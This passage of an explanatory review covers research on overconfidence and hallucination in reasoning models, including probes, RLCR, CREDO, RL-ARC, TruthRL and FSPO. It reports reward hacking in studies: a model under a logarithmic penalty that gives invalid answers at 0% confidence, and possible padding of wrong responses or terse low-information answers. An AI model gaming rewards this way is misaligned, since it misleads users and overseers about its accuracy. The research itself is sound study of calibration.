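| Natural Questions | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe had an advantage because it learned from thousands of graded answers. A low ECE is also easy to achieve on a test as hard as SimpleQA Verified, where stating 7% confidence every time would be almost perfectly calibrated. But the probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.913 versus 0.812 on EntityQuestions and 0.826 versus 0.705 on Natural Questions.

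This signal mostly reflected which questions the model could answer, rather than which of its answers to a given question were right. When Qwen3-14B gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for separating them was only 0.650. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most common answer.

Xi and colleagues then replaced the confidence percentages in the model's reasoning with the probe's scores and fine-tuned the base model on the result. On the three tests other than TriviaQA, average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. A model trained without the replacement scores was almost as badly calibrated as the original. The stated percentages were therefore poor largely because of how the model expressed its confidence, not because it completely lacked information.

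Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes outperformed stated confidence in all three subject areas it tested, and usually worked better after the model had solved the problem than before. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) argues that calibration training mainly changes how a model's last layers turn an existing signal into words.

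### Does reinforcement learning remove the signal?

Good probe results in a finished reasoning model don't show what training did to the signal, because the signal might have been stronger before training. *Honesty Is a Race* includes a more direct test with logic puzzles. In each puzzle, a model with 3 billion parameters had to decide whether a goal followed from a set of facts and rules. For example, if *p*1 and *p*2 are true and together imply *p*3, and *p*3 implies *p*4, then the goal *p*4 follows. If the last rule instead requires *p*6, which nothing establishes, *p*4 doesn't follow.

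The researchers deliberately rewarded the model for answering that a goal followed, even when it gave no valid proof. Answering that the goal didn't follow earned a reward only if the model also correctly listed everything that did follow. When the reward for an unproved answer was high enough, the model learned to answer that the goal followed on almost every puzzle, whether or not it was true. Yet a probe trained before reinforcement learning could still predict the correct answer from the model's activations afterwards, so training had changed the model's answers without erasing that information.

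Using the old probe matters because a new one might have found a different signal that training had created. But the puzzles contained everything needed to solve them, so the result may not apply to facts a model has to recall. The probe also tracked whether a goal followed, not how likely the model was to be wrong. Training rewarded an unproved claim even when it was false, whereas an ordinary outcome reward only rewards a guess when it is right.

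### Tests that could separate the explanations

The explanations predict different changes in right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If a model has become more willing to guess, it should abstain less often without giving fewer right answers. If it has lost knowledge, it should give fewer right answers even if it abstains as often as before. The change from o1 to o3 fits guessing better, since o3 gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The poor TriviaQA scores of some models trained only on mathematics fit lost knowledge better, although repetition and other failures to give a usable answer could also have lowered those scores.

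Testing a model with reasoning turned off shows whether its errors come from the chain of thought or from lasting damage to the model. If the chain of thought causes the errors, accuracy should improve without it, but reasoning usually helps models answer factual questions. Errors in the chain of thought may therefore explain particular wrong answers but not a general decline in recall.

The cause could also be a change that developers made to both reasoning and conventional models. *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* points out that GPT-4o, a conventional model, also declined fewer questions and hallucinated more, and argues that reasoning probably isn't the cause. Because the paper compares released models, it can't identify which change in training was responsible.

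| Explanation | A test that could count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Errors grow in the chain | Lengthen the same model's reasoning | Mixed, and often due to fewer abstentions |
| Exploration keeps answers too random | Track entropy during training | Entropy usually falls |
| Discarded reasoning leads to invented accounts | Keep the earlier reasoning in later turns | Transluce's comparison of models doesn't isolate this |
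| Training damages stored facts | Ask for the same facts in other ways, before and after training | Prompts can recover some facts, but few studies compare a model with its backbone |
| Training erases signals of doubt | Apply one probe before and after training | The signal for the correct answer survived in *Honesty Is a Race*, on logic puzzles |

The last test would be especially useful on closed-book questions. If a probe trained on the backbone still identified the questions that the reasoning model couldn't answer, that would suggest the model gives false answers because it fails to use or express this information. If the probe failed, researchers would need to train a new one on the reasoning model to find out whether the signal had disappeared or only changed form.

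## Can a different reward produce reasoning models that know their limits?

A different reward can make small reasoning models much better calibrated and much more likely to abstain, with accuracy either unchanged or lower by up to several percentage points. The ordinary outcome reward is therefore at least part of the problem. But the models in these experiments were overconfident before reinforcement learning began, and even with the better rewards they remain poor at judging which obscure facts they can recall correctly.

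### A penalty for misplaced confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made a small change to the usual reward. Their model writes its reasoning and answer, then a short analysis of what might be wrong, then a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

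$$R = z-(q-z)^2$$

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

The obvious worry is that a model could avoid the penalty by giving nonsense answers with 0% confidence. To see why this doesn't pay, suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right. The expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]$$

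The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the penalty in brackets is smallest when *q* equals *p*. It is then *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). An honest model therefore expects

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

The expected reward rises with *p*, the probability that the answer is right, so the model still gains by being right. An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.25 on average, one with a 90% chance earns 0.81, and a nonsense answer earns 0.

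However, RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, given with 10% confidence, earns an average reward of 0.01, which is still more than the zero for abstaining. The model learns to attach a confidence to each guess, and someone else has to decide which guesses to use.

The formula also changes which improvements earn the most reward. Under the ordinary reward, raising the chance of success by 10 percentage points always gains 0.10. Under RLCR, going from 10% to 20% on a hard problem gains only 0.03, while going from 80% to 90% on an easier one gains 0.17. This weaker incentive on hard problems might explain some of the accuracy losses that later studies found.

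### Why a logarithmic penalty can fail

Not every proper scoring rule would work in place of the Brier score. A logarithmic penalty charges −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. Honesty is again the best policy for any given answer, and the expected reward becomes

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At *p* = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so it does better by not trying whenever its answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Increasing the reward for correct answers lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty exceeds any fixed multiple of *p* when *p* is small enough.

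Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, which gave it zero accuracy but perfect calibration. With the Brier penalty, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

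The collapse did not occur on ordinary questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, the logarithmic version got 59.5% right and the Brier version 62.1%. A reward that a model could exploit in theory may therefore be harmless on some training data.

### What RLCR changed

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either 20,000 HotpotQA questions or 15,000 math problems. They removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the step that made forecasts overconfident in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

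Each cell below gives the result before training, after training with the ordinary outcome reward, and after RLCR.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7%, 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.53, 0.37, 0.03 | 0.54, 0.50, 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | 53.3%, 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.40, 0.46, 0.21 | 0.54, 0.50, 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics tests | 56.1%, 72.9%, 72.7% | 0.39, 0.26, 0.10 | 0.56, 0.47, 0.67 |
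| Mathematics | Five other tests | 47.8%, 52.5%, 50.9% | 0.45, 0.49, 0.25 | 0.53, 0.52, 0.60 |

RLCR improved calibration and discrimination everywhere, and its accuracy was at most two points lower than with the ordinary reward and sometimes higher. The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar tasks, where expected calibration error (ECE) was still above 0.2.

Adding accuracy to ECE suggests that the model trained on HotpotQA stated about 93% confidence on average before training and almost 100% after training with the ordinary reward. That reward made the model's existing overconfidence somewhat worse and, more importantly, did not correct it.

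The comparison was not quite fair, because the RLCR model analysed its uncertainty before stating a percentage and the ordinary model did not. When the researchers asked the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty too, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

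The results on closed-book questions, from the models trained on HotpotQA, are less impressive. The ordinary reward's result comes first and RLCR's second.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.4%, 12.1% | 0.88, 0.34 | 0.50, 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2%, 60.8% | 0.38, 0.06 | 0.50, 0.73 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8%, 91.3% | 0.09, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.73 |

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, RLCR made calibration worse. The ordinary model's near-certainty happened to suit an easy test, while the RLCR model was underconfident. Assuming its errors in confidence all ran in one direction on each test, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of about 15 points, while its accuracy differed by 79 points. Training had lowered the model's confidence in general, but that confidence only weakly reflected how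 hard an unfamiliar kind of question was.

One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The ordinary model answered "Laurence C. Smith" with 100% confidence. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, after remarking that this was not a well-known figure in the field. Both names are wrong, so a user who saw only the answer would be no better off with the RLCR model.

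### Does the calibration penalty reduce accuracy?

Several groups have since trained models with RLCR to compare it with their own methods. The table gives accuracy on the kind of task used in training.

| Study | Model and task | Ordinary reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B distilled from R1, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% |
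| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, programming | 58.1% | 55.3% |

The loss is typically two or three points, but it was more than seven for the distilled Llama model, and one study found none. Every group except Damani and colleagues was promoting a competing or additional method, so these groups may not have tuned RLCR as carefully as their own methods. One way to avoid the loss is to reward the answer and the confidence separately, as Ma and colleagues do. Three other refinements, all from 2026, address different weaknesses.

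### Widening the range of starting confidences

A model rarely learns from problems it almost never solves, and it likewise rarely learns to use confidence levels it almost never states. If it states 95% confidence in nearly every attempt at a question, training has almost no lower-confidence answers to reinforce.

Real models start out close to this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that three open models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses. RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error, but the model still used only a few high values when stating its confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

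The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence stated in each with a target like the one in DCPO, halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, since 61% of the original targets were exactly 0% or 100%. For wrong responses, the model is trained on the confidence but not the reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to produce bad solutions.

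Starting RLCR from CalibSFT lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight other tests, half of them mainly about factual recall. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2% on mathematics and from 44.0% to 45.7% on the other tests. Four other calibration methods also improved when they started from CalibSFT.

Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning made the model less overconfident, but its confidence scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the non-mathematical tests, CalibSFT alone cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. Adding RLCR raised AUROC to 0.713.

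Fine-tuning before RLCR can also reduce accuracy. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues tried a different warm-up, fine-tuning the model on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the drop came from this formatting error rather than from lost knowledge.

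### Reading confidence from a trained signal

Fan and colleagues attribute the narrow range of stated confidence values to the fact that the model writes its confidence as text. When a model writes a number such as "0.9", the reward affects that number only indirectly, by making whole sampled numbers more or less likely.

Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has written its answer and a short analysis, software compares the probabilities it assigns to the two tokens:

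$$c=\frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high})+P(\text{low})}$$

If the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02, the confidence *c* is 75%. Because *c* varies smoothly with the model's parameters, training can adjust it directly towards a target, as in ordinary supervised learning. The usual outcome reward still trains the answer.

CREDO was more accurate and better calibrated than ordinary GRPO and RLCR on the mathematics and programming tasks it was trained for. In mathematics, the half of its answers with the highest confidence were 98.6% correct, compared with 95.2% for RLCR and 92.7% for ordinary GRPO. In programming, the figures were 88.5%, 80.9% and 79.7%. CREDO's confidence values allowed 372 different cut-offs for accepting mathematics answers, compared with 15 for RLCR.

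Some of these gains come from a part of CREDO that is separate from its new way of reading confidence. CREDO also gives extra weight to attempts whose outcome was far from what the model predicted, such as a confident mistake. Accuracy fell in both domains when the researchers removed this weighting.

A simpler test in the same paper gives better evidence about the cause of overconfidence. The researchers took models trained in the ordinary way and averaged over the probabilities each one gave to different digits, instead of using the single number it wrote. In mathematics, this raised ordinary GRPO's AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864, similar to RLCR's 0.852 with the same method. ECE hardly changed, at 0.192. The model trained with the ordinary reward still had useful information about which answers were right, but the percentages were still too high. Fan and colleagues did not test recall of facts,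 so it is unclear whether the same holds there.

### Confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer

RL-ARC, from Lee and Lee, addresses RLCR's loss of accuracy and its remaining overconfidence on unfamiliar tasks. The model states separate confidences in its reasoning (*r*) and its answer (*q*). The reward falls as the gap between *r* and *q* grows if the answer is right, and with the square of *r* if the answer is wrong. RL-ARC adds these penalties to RLCR's.

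Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics was 56.5%, almost the same as its 56.9% with the ordinary reward. Its ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.22 with RLCR and 0.40 with the ordinary reward. The distilled Llama model's accuracy fell from 59.5% with the ordinary reward to 56.7%, a much smaller drop than with RLCR.

On three tests of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell from 0.56 with the ordinary reward to 0.23 with RLCR and 0.19 with RL-ARC, while accuracy stayed between 40% and 41%. Both calibration methods made the model less confident, but its confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.54 for both).

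RL-ARC's reward may produce some of this reduction mechanically, because the added penalties mean that it is no longer a proper scoring rule. Suppose both penalties have a weight of 1 and the model has a probability *p* of being right. Its best choice of *r* is then *pq*, and its best choice of *q* is

$$q=\frac{p}{1+p(1-p)}$$

At *p* = 0.5, the best confidence to state is 40%, not 50%. A reward that favours understatement will lower an overconfident model's ECE whether or not the model has learned anything about its errors. Lee and Lee's breakdown fits this. With only the penalty for wrong answers, ECE on unfamiliar tasks was lowest, at 0.15, but AUROC was 0.53, slightly below RLCR's 0.54. The Qwen3-8B results are more encouraging because AUROC also rose, from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 on other tasks.

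### Rewarding abstention

With all these methods, the model still answers every question. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Because GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, this second reward has the same effect as the usual 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

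Unlike Shi and colleagues' experiment, this one varies only the reward, which makes it the cleanest test of the incentive to guess. The models trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and were then tested from memory on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives averages over the four sets, and its last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate on attempts |
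|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Two-level | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Three-level | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Two-level | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Three-level | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |

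Both models abstained on about 15% of questions before training. The ordinary reward almost eliminated abstention and produced more wrong answers, on factual questions as well as mathematics. The three-level reward increased abstention and reduced wrong answers. The incentive to guess is therefore a cause of guessing in these models, although they already gave many wrong answers before this training.

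Llama gave 5.7 fewer right answers per hundred questions with the three-level reward than with the two-level one, but also 42.8 fewer wrong ones. The three-level reward is the better choice for Llama unless a wrong answer does less than about an eighth as much harm as a right answer does good. Qwen gave 10 fewer right answers and 57.7 fewer wrong ones.

The choice of reward for abstaining also matters. Wei and colleagues varied this reward for Llama on CRAG questions, this time supplying retrieved documents. Each reward sets a threshold, which is the chance of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

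| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers per hundred questions, along with about 1 right answer. Raising it again to 0.5 removed fewer than 4 wrong answers and 6 right ones, a trade few users would want. Abstention changed gradually here, without the sudden switch to constant abstention reported in *Honesty Is a Race*. That experiment included a much harsher penalty, and its model had few abstentions to learn from at the start.

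### Does learned abstention carry over to new topics?

Training with the three-level reward transferred fairly well from CRAG to other kinds of question. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the Llama model abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training, so it had not simply learned to refuse unfamiliar questions.

Supervised fine-tuning had that effect. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the model to write "I don't know" on training questions it had failed in all 256 attempts, and to give the right answer on the rest. The fine-tuned model abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before fine-tuning.

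Transfer was weaker on the hardest factual questions, those in MuSiQue, which need several steps of recall. Without documents, the Llama model trained with the three-level reward answered 8.2% of them correctly and 16.0% incorrectly, so it would have earned more reward by abstaining on all of them.

Abstention training also doesn't teach models to give accurate confidence percentages. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Doubling those numbers and subtracting 1 gives TruthRL's reward, so the incentives are the same. They then told the model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary reward and 0.03 for RLCR. A reward with a single threshold trains a model to judge whether its confidence is above or below that threshold, but not to distinguish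 60% confidence from 95%.

### Rewarding true statements in the reasoning

Li and Ng's method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. It splits the chain of thought into sentences and compares each with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question. A checking model scores a sentence 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait" or "Let me think". FSPO adds the average of these scores to the usual reward for a right answer.

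FSPO then adjusts the training signal sentence by sentence. If a response scores above its group's average, GRPO makes all of it more likely, but FSPO makes the contradicted sentences less likely. If a response scores below average, FSPO makes its supported sentences more likely.

Li and Ng trained on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Each cell lists the scores before and after FSPO training, and higher scores are better.

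| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% | 65.2% → 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% | 73.2% → 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% | 77.5% → 86.2% |

These gains are large, but they are measured against the same models before training. Some of the improvement could come from learning to give a usable answer, particularly on HaluEval, where two of the models started well below the score for random guessing. Li and Ng also make a more relevant comparison, plotting FSPO against ordinary GRPO on the same data for Qwen2.5-7B. FSPO stays ahead on both HaluEval and a mathematics test. It also beats a version that adds the factuality score to the reward without adjusting individual sentences.

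HaluEval scores improved only up to 2,000 factual training questions. Mathematics scores held steady with 1,000 to 4,000 of these questions and fell with 8,000.

As a side effect, the sentence-level adjustment can reinforce true sentences more strongly in wrong responses than in right ones. Suppose six of eight responses are right and all eight have the same factuality score. As in ordinary GRPO, each right response has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. FSPO reverses the sign for supported sentences in the wrong responses, which gives them an advantage of +1.73, three times that of supported sentences in the right responses. A model could in principle learn to pad its wrong responses with true but useless statements.

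### Scoring well by saying less

A factuality score that averages over sentences can also reward a model for saying less. Suppose a user asks for a scientist's biography. A response with nine true sentences and one false one scores (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8, while the single sentence "She was a scientist" scores 1. Training on this score alone would favour the second response, and the model would appear to hallucinate less because it was giving the user almost no information. Adding up the scores instead of averaging them would reward padding, since ten trivial true sentences would outscore five informative ones.

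FSPO has some protection, because its questions have definite answers and the model loses a point if it doesn't give them. Li and Ng also found that responses from FSPO were about as long as those from ordinary GRPO. A request for a biography has no single correct answer to check against, so a developer would have to reward detail and relevance separately, and a model might exploit those scores too.

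Factuality rewards also need something to check responses against. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) criticizes existing methods for depending largely on external knowledge to detect hallucinations. It also describes another method, RLFH, that splits a response into claims and bases the reward on a judgement of each. FSPO needs suitable passages for every question, so it is hard to apply to subjects that reference works cover poorly, where models are probably most likely to invent things. RLCR and TruthRL need only a reference answer.

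### From experiments to released models

Most of TruthRL's authors work at Meta, and several of CREDO's work at Alibaba's Qwen unit. But the main comparisons in both papers use open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the papers don't establish whether Meta or Alibaba uses such a reward in the models it releases.
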